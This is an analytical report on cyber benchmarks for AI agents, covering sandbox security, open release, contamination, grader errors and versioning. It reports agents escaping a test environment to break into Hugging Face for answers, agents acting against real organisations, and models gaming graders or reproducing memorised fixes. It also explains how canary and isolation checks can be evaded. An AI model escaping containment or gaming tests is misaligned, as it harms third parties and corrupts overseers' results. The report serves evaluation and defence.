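Testers can also stop early based on the results so far. Inspect has a feature for this, and AISI's *Early Stopping* gives the example of skipping further repeats of a question that a model keeps getting right. A separate AISI tool, optstop, tracks the uncertainty for each question and for the benchmark as a whole. It stops when the estimate is precise enough or has settled, and otherwise uses the full budget. In AISI's tests, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the score estimates.

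Those tests used benchmarks of mathematics, science and writing, and the savings would be smaller for an evaluation that planned few runs. Cyber tests pose a further difficulty because one rare success can be the most important result. Claude Opus 4.6 produced only two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, and a tester who stopped after 50 failures would probably have reported zero. optstop therefore calls for more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

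### The benchmark as a target

Abdelnabi and colleagues argued in May 2026 that designers of cyber benchmarks can't assume the agent will attack the intended target. These benchmarks test whether an agent can find weaknesses in computer systems, and the test environment is itself a computer system, often with the answers stored in it. If the environment is easier to break than the target, a capable agent may get its score by breaking the environment instead. They conclude that the environment must be more secure than the target.

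They cite an audit in which agents got near-perfect scores on well-known benchmarks without solving the tasks. The audit shows that the benchmarks had weaknesses, but because some of the agents were told to cheat, it is weaker evidence of how often agents would exploit them unprompted.

Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, which rely on the model's training to make it behave, from outer ones, which are built into the environment. Current benchmarks rely almost entirely on the inner kind. That is a poor choice for a test that rewards thinking like an attacker. They propose several outer protections:

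- **Isolation.** Hardware should separate the agent from other systems, and the answers should sit where the agent's account has no access. The grader should also verify that the agent completed the task.
- **Hidden marker values.** The tester places random strings, called canaries, where an honest agent has no reason to look. In Shelfmark, one might sit beside the grader's copy of the flag. If the agent repeats it, the tester discards the score.
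- **A budget for cheating.** Before using a benchmark, the tester pays an agent's costs to attack the environment, up to $10,000 for example. If the agent fails, and ordinary tasks cost less than that to solve, a high score more probably reflects skill.
- **Review of logs.** Software outside the agent's reach records its commands, the files it opens and the information it brings in, and the tester checks how it reached its answer.

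Log review also catches honest mistakes. An agent may write a buggy program to test the target and attribute the resulting crash to a flaw in the target. A grader that checks only for a crash would give the agent credit.

None of these measures is enough alone, as Abdelnabi and colleagues accept. An agent that reads the answer without repeating the canary goes unnoticed. The cheating budget has to be spent again for each stronger model, and ExploitGym scores roughly doubled in four months. The basic rule is also very demanding for the hardest benchmarks. Agents in ExploitGym have to break the Linux kernel, so the environment can't rely on that kernel to contain them.

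### What changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers. OpenAI (2026) had considered the environment highly isolated, and was running the test without its usual filters against cyber misuse in order to measure the models' full ability. The incident strongly supports the rule that Abdelnabi and colleagues had published two months earlier.

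OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, accepting that this would slow research, and shut down the unreleased model involved. It also promised better monitoring of internal tests. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, agreed to assess the models' behaviour independently. In August, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. The company also redrew its network boundaries so that an agent that takes over one job can't reach the internet or internal networks from there alone.

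In a second incident, which involved no escape, agents in one of AISI's cyber range tests took action against real people and organisations. AISI discovered this on 28 July and found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its investigation found no resulting harm. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a human attacker would have. Better isolation of the answers would not have helped, but someone watching the runs could have stopped them sooner. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the actions only after they had happened.

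In some of the runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some agents broke them even with correct instructions. Checking that a task has a working solution, as Inspect Cyber recommends, is therefore a safety measure as well as a way to get valid scores. The check has to cover the agent's instructions as well as the machines.

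AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each test, whereas cyber ranges used to have access by default. It is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and more checks that agents can solve tasks by the intended route. It has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the log. Tighter network rules may lower some scores, because agents lose tools and information that a real attacker would have. Comparisons with earlier results will need to allow for this.

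In October, the European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiry the first test of the limits of the EU's AI rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

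*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could follow in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Although the EU's AI Act exempts research, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the law covers this.

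The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, has a similar gap. Its sponsors named the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, they would have to report only serious events that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers would apparently not have to report a breach during a benchmark run, like the one the sponsors named.

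## What open release is meant to achieve

Most developers of cyber benchmarks publish their work, even though a public test of hacking ability can also help hackers. Deason and colleagues, who built the security operations tests in Meta's suite (CyberSOCEval), make one of the fullest arguments for publishing. They argue that without a shared test, AI developers lack a "north star" to guide their work and security teams lack a reliable way to choose a model. They describe models' low scores in 2025 as a "hill to climb" and encourage others to add tasks.

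Laid out in order, the argument is a chain:

1. Anyone can run the test and check published results.
2. AI developers treat the score as a target and build better models.
3. Security teams compare models before choosing one.
4. Outsiders find mistakes and add tasks, so the test improves.
5. Defenders end up with better tools.

Meta made a similar case when it launched Purple Llama in 2023, writing that AI developers can't solve these problems "in a vacuum". Open release is ultimately meant to produce better tools for defenders, but this is the intended effect with the least evidence.

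### Running the test

The security company Sophos tested models in 2024 on searching logs, summarising incidents and rating their severity. It did not release its tests, so nobody else could check the results or try a newer model. CyberSOCEval came out in September 2025, and by October an outside team had reported scores on half of it in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*.

Outside groups also use other open benchmarks. Princeton HAL runs agents on Cybench and publishes their costs and an analysis of their failures. The Inspect Evals collection includes a version of Wang and colleagues' CyberGym benchmark for AISI's Inspect framework. According to AISI, Inspect had more than 50 contributors within months of its release, including leading AI companies and other safety institutes.

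Not everyone has the storage to run an open benchmark. The ready-made environments for ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, take up about 70 GB per bug, or nearly 3 TB for all 41. Epoch AI takes its ExploitBench results from the public leaderboard, so its listing is not an independent check of the scores.

Access to models is another obstacle to reproducing results. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran ExploitGym with OpenAI's usual safety filters on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt that GPT-5.5 made under the default instructions. An outsider with the complete benchmark but only an ordinary account therefore could not have reproduced the published score.

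### A target for developers

Large AI companies regularly report scores on open benchmarks, but that doesn't show that the benchmarks influenced how they trained their models. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) provides more evidence of such influence. It describes how a small research team worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws in code, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided skills that clearly favour attackers, such as writing malware.

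Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench and CyberGym, partly because outside tests help show that a company isn't "simply teaching to" its own. With ten attempts per challenge, the model solved 76.5% of a Cybench subset, compared with 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. On CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the known flaws with a limit of $2 per task. With 30 attempts, at about $45 per task, it reproduced 66.7% and found previously unknown flaws in over 33% of the projects.

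Anthropic used the open benchmarks to check its defensive training, but it doesn't say that the benchmarks determined what to train. The gains also reflect any other changes between the models. Both benchmarks mostly reward offensive work, namely capturing flags and triggering bugs.

The team had to improvise a test of patching, so it asked Claude to patch the vulnerabilities in CyberGym and then compare its patches with the official ones. Claude judged 15% of its patches equivalent, but Anthropic notes that a correct patch can differ from the official one. Anthropic also called for more evaluations of defensive skills. Its post gives no score on CyberSOCEval, which had been released 18 days earlier.

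### Comparing models before buying

Deason and colleagues say their scores can help security teams choose a model, but think many organisations will still want private tests based on their own data. If Shelfmark's library wanted a model to monitor its login records, it could use public scores to cut a long list to three and then try those models on its own logs.

It is hard to tell how many buyers do this. The customers Anthropic quotes in its post judged Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their own work. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, said the model cut its agents' average time to process a new vulnerability report by 44% and improved accuracy by 25%. Such figures are more directly relevant to a buyer than benchmark scores. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and the post doesn't explain how HackerOne measured the gains.

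### Corrections, new tasks and reuse

The clearest benefit of openness so far has been in finding errors. For example, Microsoft's bug report led to the corrected CyberSOCEval scores. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues found four errors in an archive of public CTF challenges while building a training set from it for *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), and reported them to the archive's maintainers.

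The security company depthfirst examined failures on CyberGym and found tasks in which the description, the patch and the answer key did not agree. A wiki page, *CyberGym Benchmark*, reports that Microsoft did a similar analysis of its MDASH system. In 82% of the cases where MDASH reported a flaw in the wrong part of the code, the task description was vague and named no function or file. Companies have a motive to blame the test for their own failures, but others can check the complaint because the tasks are public.

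There is less evidence that outsiders add tasks. By March 2025, the Purple Llama repository had 2,926 stars (bookmarks) and 486 forks (copies), according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Both numbers indicate interest, but most forks may never lead to a contribution.

Researchers seem more inclined to build new benchmarks from parts of old ones. ExploitGym took tasks and bug-triggering inputs from CyberGym, and Shi and colleagues extended CyberGym's approach to cover patching. This is only partly a community effort, because Zhun Wang, Jingxuan He and Dawn Song worked on all three benchmarks. CAIBench, which includes borrowed benchmarks, is a better example of reuse by outsiders.

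Reuse saves a lot of work because someone has already rebuilt the old software and confirmed the bug, but it can also pass on mistakes. If CyberGym describes a bug wrongly, any benchmark that copies the description will also mislead the agents it tests.

### Training on open tasks

Zhuo and colleagues used open challenges to train models as well as to test them. They took CTF challenges from pwn.college, a teaching site developed by Arizona State University, and removed three that also appeared in their test benchmarks, which left 658. A language model wrote the files needed to run each challenge in a container. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, then attempted the challenges.

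The researchers kept only runs that captured the flag, and at most two per challenge, so that easy challenges would not dominate. That left 486 runs covering 274 challenges. They then fine-tuned several Qwen3 models on these runs, which means that they continued the models' training so that the models learned to imitate the successful attempts. The largest, Qwen3-32B, improved on all three test benchmarks:

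| Benchmark | Challenges | Before | After | Extra challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% | about 16 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% | about 11 |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | about 5 |
| All three | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% | about 32 |

Half the gain comes from InterCode-CTF, whose challenges are at high-school level. But 486 examples is a very small training set, and the 32B model's scores were still rising almost linearly as the researchers added more.

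Milner and colleagues object that nobody examined how the agents in these runs got their flags. If the runs include shortcuts like those they found in other agents, the model learns those too. The improved scores don't rule this out, because the three test benchmarks also check only the flag and would reward the same shortcuts.

*CVE-Factory* (2026) applied the idea to real vulnerabilities, automatically generating more than 1,000 training environments and releasing all the code, data and models. Training on these environments raised Qwen3-32B's score from 5.3% to 35.8% on LiveCVEBench, a set of 190 tasks from the same project, and put it ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the gain could come from familiarity with the task format, because the training and test tasks have a common origin. But the model's score also rose from 12.5% to 31.3% on Terminal Bench, a general test of command-line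 work, so it seems to have learned broader skills.

### Adoption and better defence

Stars, contributors and leaderboard entries measure adoption. Better defence would mean that security teams fix more flaws or catch more intruders because the benchmark exists, and none of the results above shows that. HackerOne's figures concern real defensive work but do not measure what a benchmark contributed to it. CTF-Dojo shows only that open tasks can make a model better at attack exercises.

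Building benchmarks has uncovered flaws in real software. Work on *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests agents on 13 mobile apps, found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. The researchers reported them all to the apps' maintainers, who have so far assigned public CVEs to six. However, this benefit came from building and running the benchmark, so the researchers could have achieved it without publishing anything.

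Researchers could test the argument directly by giving some security teams a tool that its developers had improved using CyberSOCEval, giving similar teams the earlier version, and comparing how many real incidents each group caught. Such a study would be slow and expensive, which probably helps explain why supporters of open release mostly cite adoption.

### Help for attackers

Material that trains a defender's model can also train an attacker's. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their method lowers the technical barrier to building powerful agents. Attackers have a particular reason to train open-weight models, because a company can filter requests to the models it hosts, as OpenAI did on ExploitGym, but not requests to a model running on the attacker's own computer.

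Zhang and colleagues published all their code and data when they released Cybench in 2024. They conceded that publication might speed up the arrival of stronger hacking agents, and noted that some other researchers had withheld the details of similar work.

Cybench justified its open release partly on the grounds that agents could not yet complete difficult tasks, which limited the harm they could do. That was true in 2024, but Claude Mythos Preview has since solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it, so anyone releasing a new attack benchmark today needs a different reason.

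Zhang and colleagues also compared their agent and benchmark to Metasploit, an open-source tool for testing whether systems can withstand break-ins. Defenders use such tools widely, although attackers use them too. The researchers cite an argument that restrictions would mainly hurt law-abiding users, since criminals can get equivalent tools on the black market. The comparison fits the agent better than the tasks, because Metasploit helps people carry out tests, whereas tasks with automatic graders can also help make the next model more capable.

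Another reason was that similar work was already public, so one more release would add little risk. Later researchers have used the same reasoning. *HackWorld* (2025), which tests agents on attacking web applications, justifies its release partly on the grounds that others had already published comparable frameworks. MobileCybench followed the example of Cybench and BountyBench. Each release may add little risk, but if every team considers only its own release, nobody assesses the combined risk.

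Zhang and colleagues also argued that governments need evidence about what agents can do before they regulate them, and that scientists need to be able to reproduce results. Both reasons have become stronger as models have improved, but neither requires publishing every task, since a regulator could get the evidence through private access.

Withholding a benchmark would hinder attackers more for some types of task than for others. CTF challenges and many solutions are already on the internet. Zhuo and colleagues built a pipeline that turns a challenge into a working container in half a second on average, and 650 of the 658 challenges passed every automatic check in three separate rounds. Keeping a CTF benchmark private therefore does very little to hinder an attacker. Exploitation tasks take more expert work to prepare, and the ExploitGym team could validate fewer than half of its candidate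 V8 bugs. Withholding these would probably delay an attacker more.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues included in ExploitGym only vulnerabilities that the software's developers had already patched, and they promise to withhold any new ones found through the benchmark. This protects people who install updates promptly, but those still running old versions remain exposed.

Tests of refusal carry a different risk. *CyberDualEval* (2026) measures whether models refuse dangerous requests while still helping with legitimate security work. Its ethics statement says that attackers could use the benchmark to study where a model starts refusing and test ways around its refusals, but that this is unlikely.

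### Public answers and tuning to the score

Published solutions can spoil a test if models learn them in training. Zhuo and colleagues measured how much it helps a model to have a solution in front of it. They collected 8,361 write-ups, in which CTF players explain how they solved a challenge, and matched 252 of them to 150 of their challenges. They removed the flags and gave six models one write-up for each challenge that had a match. The average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217. A model that had only seen a write-up in training might benefit less, since it would have to recall the solution.

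Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) publish one of their worked exploits for *CVE-Bench* as an example but withhold most of the others to prevent contamination. They consider the public graders sufficient for testing a model. The graders are sufficient for someone who trusts the benchmark, but an outsider who suspects that a task is impossible has no solution to run.

Developers can also tune an agent to a benchmark without learning any answers. In *SELFOP*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) improved an agent's written instructions without changing the model. The agent attempted fewer than 200 CyberGym tasks, and the same model then analysed each result and suggested changes to the instructions. The method kept changes supported by several tasks.

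On CyberGym, tuning the instructions raised GPT-5.4-mini from 38% to 55%, above the 49% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without tuning. With tuning, GPT-5.4 rose to 67.5%, so a buyer who saw only the 55% and the 49% would wrongly conclude that the smaller model was better. The instructions written for GPT-5.4 also raised GPT-5.4-mini to 65%, so they aren't specific to one model, though they may be specific to CyberGym.

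depthfirst thinks a gap between 90% and 95% on CyberGym may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security skills. Supporters of open benchmarks can reply that developers are supposed to tune to the score, because the benchmark is meant to be a "hill to climb". This tuning is useful only if the improvement carries over to other software. Developers can check this by training on one set of tasks and testing on another from a different source, as Zhuo and colleagues did.

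Some developers ask users not to train on their tasks. The ExploitBench project advises against using the benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Bugcrowd, an ExploitBench co-author's company, builds separate training environments for leading AI models and advertises them as the "curriculum" for climbing ExploitBench's ladder. Separate environments keep the test tasks out of training, but they can still teach the exact skills being tested.

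### What the main suites release

Developers can protect some parts of a benchmark and publish the rest. OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench*, for example, is available only on request.

| Choice | Example | What stays private | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Cybench | Nothing | Others can reproduce and extend the work |
| Hold back new flaws | CyberGym | Inputs that trigger newly found flaws, until a patch exists or 90 days have passed | Developers get time to fix the software |
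| Withhold solutions | CVE-Bench | Most worked exploits | Answers stay out of training data |
| Give access on request | PostExploitBench | The dataset, until a reviewer approves the applicant | Only authorised testers should use it |
| Keep some tasks private | CWE-bench | 150 of 250 tasks | Those tasks stay out of training data |

CyberSOCEval is fully open because Deason and colleagues want wide adoption and contributions from others. Wang and colleagues argue that CyberGym helps reveal agents' limitations, and they hold back only the inputs for new flaws. MobileCybench comes with its harness, all 13 app environments and 495 automated checks. It includes only five of the flaws its researchers discovered, all of them already public.

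Each restriction weakens part of the case for openness. Applicants for PostExploitBench should use an institutional email address and wait for a manual review, which puts independent researchers at a disadvantage. Outsiders can inspect CWE-bench's method through its public tasks but must rely on Collinear AI for results on the private ones. A private portion seems justified despite this when companies use the benchmark to decide whether a model is safe to release. Restricting access does more harm when a benchmark is meant to help small teams build defensive tools.

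The suites' licences differ too. Purple Llama's components have permissive licences that allow research and commercial use. Ecosyste.ms' *CVE-Bench* lists CVE-Bench under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. According to a summary of the ExploitBench repository, its introductory file contains no licence, so a company would have to ask before building on it. The MobileCybench team had to check that each app's licence allowed them to decompile the app and redistribute modified copies.

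PostExploitBench has terms that seem to conflict. OpenCyberRange lists the dataset under Apache 2.0, but applicants must agree not to redistribute the files or use them to train or improve a model. It is unclear which terms would apply to someone who received a copy from an approved user. The training ban may deter companies with reputations to protect, but it won't stop criminals. Breaches by companies would also be hard to detect, because few developers publish their training data.

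## How suites are maintained, corrected and replaced

People can run a permissively licensed suite for as long as they like, but its scores can lose much of their meaning within a year or two. Four problems cause most of this loss: the software in the tasks stops building, the graders turn out to contain errors, the answers get into models' training data (contamination), and the best models approach the maximum score (saturation).

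### Four causes of ageing

Every task depends on other people's software. If Shelfmark's environment downloads a database program each time it starts, the task breaks when that download is no longer available. A newer version of the database might also block the intended attack without anyone noticing. Pinning each component to a fixed version prevents most of this, but a container still uses the kernel of the machine it runs on. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that one CVE-Bench task had problems on modern Linux kernels for this reason, and its developers had to repair it. Broken tasks usually lower scores, since no agent can solve a task that doesn't start.

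Grader errors can raise or lower scores. Three CVE-Bench tasks require the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The original grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server, so agents passed by contacting it themselves. The developers noticed because an agent built on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a task that should have been too hard for it. In nine other tasks, the grader searched a database's log for a particular command, which could appear there even if it had never run. Version 2 accepts only traffic from the web application in the first three tasks and requires the agent to extract specific data in the other nine.

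Zhu and colleagues report that success rates fell by up to 10% after the first of these changes and by up to 32.5% after the second. These figures are either relative drops or rates for the affected type of attack alone, because the changes affected only three (7.5%) and nine (22.5%) of the 40 tasks, too few to lower the overall score by that many percentage points. Version 2 also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success.

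Answer keys can be wrong too. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), found entries in the answer key of OpenAI's EVMbench that were marked as serious vulnerabilities but were not vulnerabilities. One described a subtraction that could wrap round to a huge number, but the version of the programming language in use stops with an error instead. A model would get credit for making the same mistake but not for reasoning correctly.

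Contamination can happen without any cheating by AI developers, because the public code and blog posts they gather as training data include many of the fixes. In CVE-Bench's second version, the containers generate the secrets that agents have to find, so a model can't recite them from an old copy of the benchmark, though it may still remember how the attack works.

Saturation, which ended Cybench's usefulness for leading models, is the easiest of the four to notice. The response that takes the least work is to make the existing tasks harder, for example by withholding the description of the bug, as CyberGym's level 0 does. This requires no new environments, but the tasks remain as exposed to contamination as before.

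### CyberSecEval 4 in Inspect Evals

The Inspect Evals version of Meta's suite downloads Meta's data from one fixed commit, a permanent snapshot of a repository, and the CyberSOCEval questions from another. Two teams that run the same version therefore get the same questions, even if Meta edits its files between the runs.

Pinning also preserves mistakes, because when Meta removes an invalid prompt, the Inspect version keeps it until someone updates the pin. Scores after the update are then based on slightly different data from earlier ones. The threat-intelligence test may also need the original reports as PDF files, which the pinned snapshot doesn't always include, so a tester may have to find them elsewhere.

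The maintainers left out two unfinished tests, although the team had already run both. The test meant to measure autonomous attacks returned made-up results for the agent's commands instead of running them on a real target. The patching test gave the model no source code and had no way to build and test the patched program, so its scores would have meant very little. The code for both tests remains in the repository for further development.

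Each version has a number and a letter, and a changelog lists the changes. The number seems to go up when a change might affect scores, and the letter when the commands for running the tests change.

| Version | Date | Main change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-A | Results from 11 April 2026 | First release, with eight tests | Starting point |
| 2-B | 16 April 2026 | Malware and threat-intelligence questions come in a fixed order by default | None on a full run, but a partial run may get different questions |
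| 3-B | 21 April 2026 | The grader can read more of the judge's answers | Phishing scores may rise |

Version 3-B corrected how the software reads verdicts from judge models. A judge has to return its verdict in a structured, machine-readable format, but some judges put formatting marks around the verdict or wrote a sentence before it. The old software couldn't read those replies and recorded a zero or a "false" without any warning. The new software can read both kinds of reply, and it logs a warning if it still can't read one.

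The error affected the phishing test and the two unfinished tests. It was most visible in the patching test with judges such as GPT-4o mini, where it lowered the models' apparent accuracy. In the phishing test, a false score of zero makes a model look worse at manipulation, and therefore safer, than it is.

The published results come from version 1-A, before the correction, and the phishing test used only three conversations per model. GPT-5 mini had the lowest average, 0.378 out of 1. If one of its three conversations received a false zero, the other two averaged 0.57, which would put it third instead of last. The averages alone are not enough to determine whether this happened. The judge in that run was GPT-4.1, which may have followed the format more reliably than GPT-4o mini.

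### What a correction does to older scores

Scores from before a correction can't be compared with scores from after it, even though the models haven't changed. Suppose an older model's phishing messages should average 0.60, but the grader fails to parse one verdict in ten and records those as zeros. The model's published score is then about 0.54. A newer model that scores 0.57 on the corrected version looks more persuasive than the older one, although it is actually slightly less persuasive.

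Maintainers can sometimes repair the old scores. The correction changed only how the software reads the judge's verdicts, so if the logs contain the judge's full replies, a program can read them again with very little computing. The CVE-Bench repairs are harder to apply to old runs. If the shortcut had been blocked, an agent that used it might have gone on to carry out the real attack, so its corrected score can't be worked out from the old log. The only solution is to run the old model again, if its developer still offers it.

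CVE-Bench changed again in January 2026, when version 2.1.0 stopped counting an uploaded file as a successful attack and required the agent to run code on the target instead. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* describes this version but gives the top result as 13%, a figure from the original 2025 paper that predates the change. *CyberEvolver*, a 2026 paper on self-improving cyber agents, uses version 2.1.0 for its own experiments. It compares them with results from other versions and agent set-ups, but presents the table as a record of progress rather than a controlled leaderboard.

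Including a version number with every published score would prevent much of this confusion. Doing so takes little effort, but even careful projects let their version numbers go out of date. The Inspect Evals report on CyberSecEval 4 gives 2-B as the current version, although the changelog on the same page goes up to 3-B.

### Evidence of memorised answers

Luca Compagna of Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, runs the Agent Security League, a leaderboard that tests whether coding agents write secure code for real projects. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes strong first results for several new models, especially Claude Opus 4.8, that looked weaker after a closer review. Some agents had found useful files left over in their workspace, and some had recalled the project's own fix from training. Testers can delete leftover files, but that doesn't stop a model from recalling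 a fix.

Later models recalled more fixes. Endor Labs confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated in 38 of 200 cases, nearly always by reproducing a memorised fix, and concluded that no instruction to the model can prevent this. In November 2026, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reported removing 63 of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions for the same reason. If the set still has about 200 tasks and each removed solution belongs to a different task, the model recalled the fix in almost a third of them.

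The removals may also explain why Claude Fable 5.2 produced working code in only 64.8% of tasks, when *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) had reported 87.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at ordinary programming. Claude Fable 5.1's security score was revised from 37.4% in that post to 36.9% in November, a difference of about one task in 200. Claude Fable 5.2 ties with the revised score and is slightly behind the original.

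These numbers depend on how Endor Labs distinguishes a fix the model recalled from one it worked out, which is difficult when the fix is short. The company also benefits commercially from evidence that AI-written code needs checking. Still, removing recalled solutions makes sense if the score is meant to predict how a model handles new flaws, which have no published fix.

Collinear AI (2026), the company behind CWE-bench, reports that one task was based on a known flaw in how a program cancels login tokens, and that the benchmark's developers had added the flaw in one more place. Three of four leading agents repaired the publicly documented places and missed the new one. These three appear to have relied on memory, although an agent could also miss the new place by searching carelessly.

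*CVE-Factory* looked for contamination in LiveCVEBench by splitting its tasks at each model's release date. The paper tested ten models in four agent frameworks, and all did worse on vulnerabilities published after the models' release, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one framework. CyberGym's developers had found no significant difference in a similar comparison.

Memorisation could explain the drop on LiveCVEBench, but newer vulnerabilities may also be different. *CVE-Factory* reports a marked shift over time in the kinds of vulnerability that appear. One way to separate the two explanations would be to test an older and a newer model on vulnerabilities published between their releases. If these vulnerabilities are inherently harder, both models should do worse on them than on earlier ones. If only the older model does worse, memorisation is the likelier cause. Release dates are only an approximate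 cutoff, because a model's training data usually ends some months earlier.

### Adding and replacing tasks

Updates to CyberSecEval have mostly added tests and kept the old ones. This preserves long-running comparisons, but the insecure-code test still uses public code that models could have been trained on since 2023. Replacing tasks removes such material, but new scores can then no longer be compared with earlier ones.

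LiveCVEBench draws its tasks from recent vulnerabilities, and its developers intend to keep adding new CVEs. A largely automatic process builds the environments, so adding tasks takes less work. The first tasks covered 14 programming languages. The instructions imitate a user's bug report, so the agent has to work out the flaw from vague symptoms instead of just matching the wording of a public advisory.

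Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that practice with a benchmark's format can raise a model's scores even if it has never seen the tasks. If they are right, regularly adding new tasks in the same format won't fully prevent inflated scores. Changing the format occasionally would help, but it would make scores harder to compare over time.

Live competitions, the source that CTFusion uses, supply new challenges without any work by the benchmark's developers, but each challenge is new only once.

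The option that takes the most work is to write everything from scratch and keep it private. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) introduces SRE-Bench, which tests how well agents reverse engineer programs without the source code. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, or over 260 hours per program. They then applied different protections against analysis to produce 262 variants with 1,572 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of five models, scored 61.4% and completely solved 31.5% of the variants.

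Spreading the work over many variants reduces it to about three hours per task, but a leak of one program would affect about 14 variants at once. Zhang reports that controlled experiments confirmed the need to keep the programs out of training data. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, so they have to trust the benchmark's developers on their quality.

### CWE-bench's public and private tasks

A held-out set is a compromise between an open benchmark and a private one. CWE-bench was fully private when it started in September 2026. Two months later, *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) announced a more open version with more coverage.

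| | Launch, September 2026 | Version 2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 250 |
| CWE types | 54 | 185 |
| Public tasks | None | 100 |
| Best pass@1 | 47% (Claude Fable 5) | 67.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The best score rose by 20 points, but this is weak evidence of progress because both the tasks and the models changed. Running Claude Fable 5 on version 2 would show how much of the rise comes from the new tasks.

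Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released the environments, graders and reference patches for the 100 public tasks. They also released the logs of all 4,400 attempts by the eleven agents and a script that recalculates the published scores. Anyone who suspects an error in a task can check and report it. The other 150 tasks stay private so that they continue to measure performance on flaws no agent has seen.

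Agents scored similarly on the two sets. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order, and an agent's two scores differed by 2.7 points on average. Some changes in order are expected because the top four agents are practically tied. A 2.7-point gap is also well within what chance would produce with sets of this size.

This agreement shows that the public tasks were a fair sample of the whole benchmark when they came out. No model had yet had a chance to train on them, though, so the agreement may not last. The November figures are most useful as a baseline. If a model released in 2027 scores 15 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination will be the first explanation to check.

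The sets don't have quite the same mix of flaws, which complicates such a comparison. The public set includes 57% of the cryptography tasks but only 16% of the input-validation tasks. An agent that is unusually good at cryptography would do better on the public set without having memorised anything. Comparing the sets one class of flaw at a time would avoid this, but some classes have only a few public tasks.

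Private tasks also become less reliable as they are reused. Each test of a hosted model sends the tasks to the model's developer, which could keep them for training. Even without a leak, a company that has its agent tested repeatedly could keep the changes that raise the private score, gradually tuning the agent to tasks the company never sees. Limiting the number of tests per company would slow this.

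Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues estimate that the strongest agent has less than an even chance of solving each of 66 CWE-bench tasks in one attempt. The benchmark covers 183 of the 956 active entries (19%) in version 5.0 of the CWE list, from October 2026. Another 511 would fit the existing format, most of them in access control, memory safety and input validation. The developers also suggest adding tasks on hardware designs and on deliberately planted malicious code.

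Two of the 185 types that CWE-bench uses were retired in the new CWE list, so only 183 count towards the coverage figure. The tasks labelled with those two types still work, but their labels are out of date.

### Renewing tasks like a price index

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose that a security benchmark should work like a consumer price index. A statistics office tracks the price of a basket of goods and changes the basket as people's buying habits change. Similarly, a benchmark would contain a representative set of tasks, which its maintainers would update as organisations patch and upgrade their systems. The researchers argue that a benchmark based on last year's vulnerabilities measures how familiar a model is with that year's problems.

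Changing the basket of tasks each year makes scores harder to compare across years. Suppose Model A scores 60% on the 2026 basket and 50% on the 2027 basket, while Model B, released a year later, scores 64% on the 2027 basket. Model B is 14 points better on the current tasks, but comparing its score with Model A's 2026 score would show a gain of only four points. Statistics offices have the same problem with price indices, and often solve it by pricing the old and new baskets in the same period so that they can link the two series.

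Benchmark maintainers could copy this by running a few older models on each new basket. This would require continued access to those models, which developers regularly withdraw. Linking also works badly near the top of the scale. If two models both scored 99% on the old basket, it can't be used to measure the gap between them.

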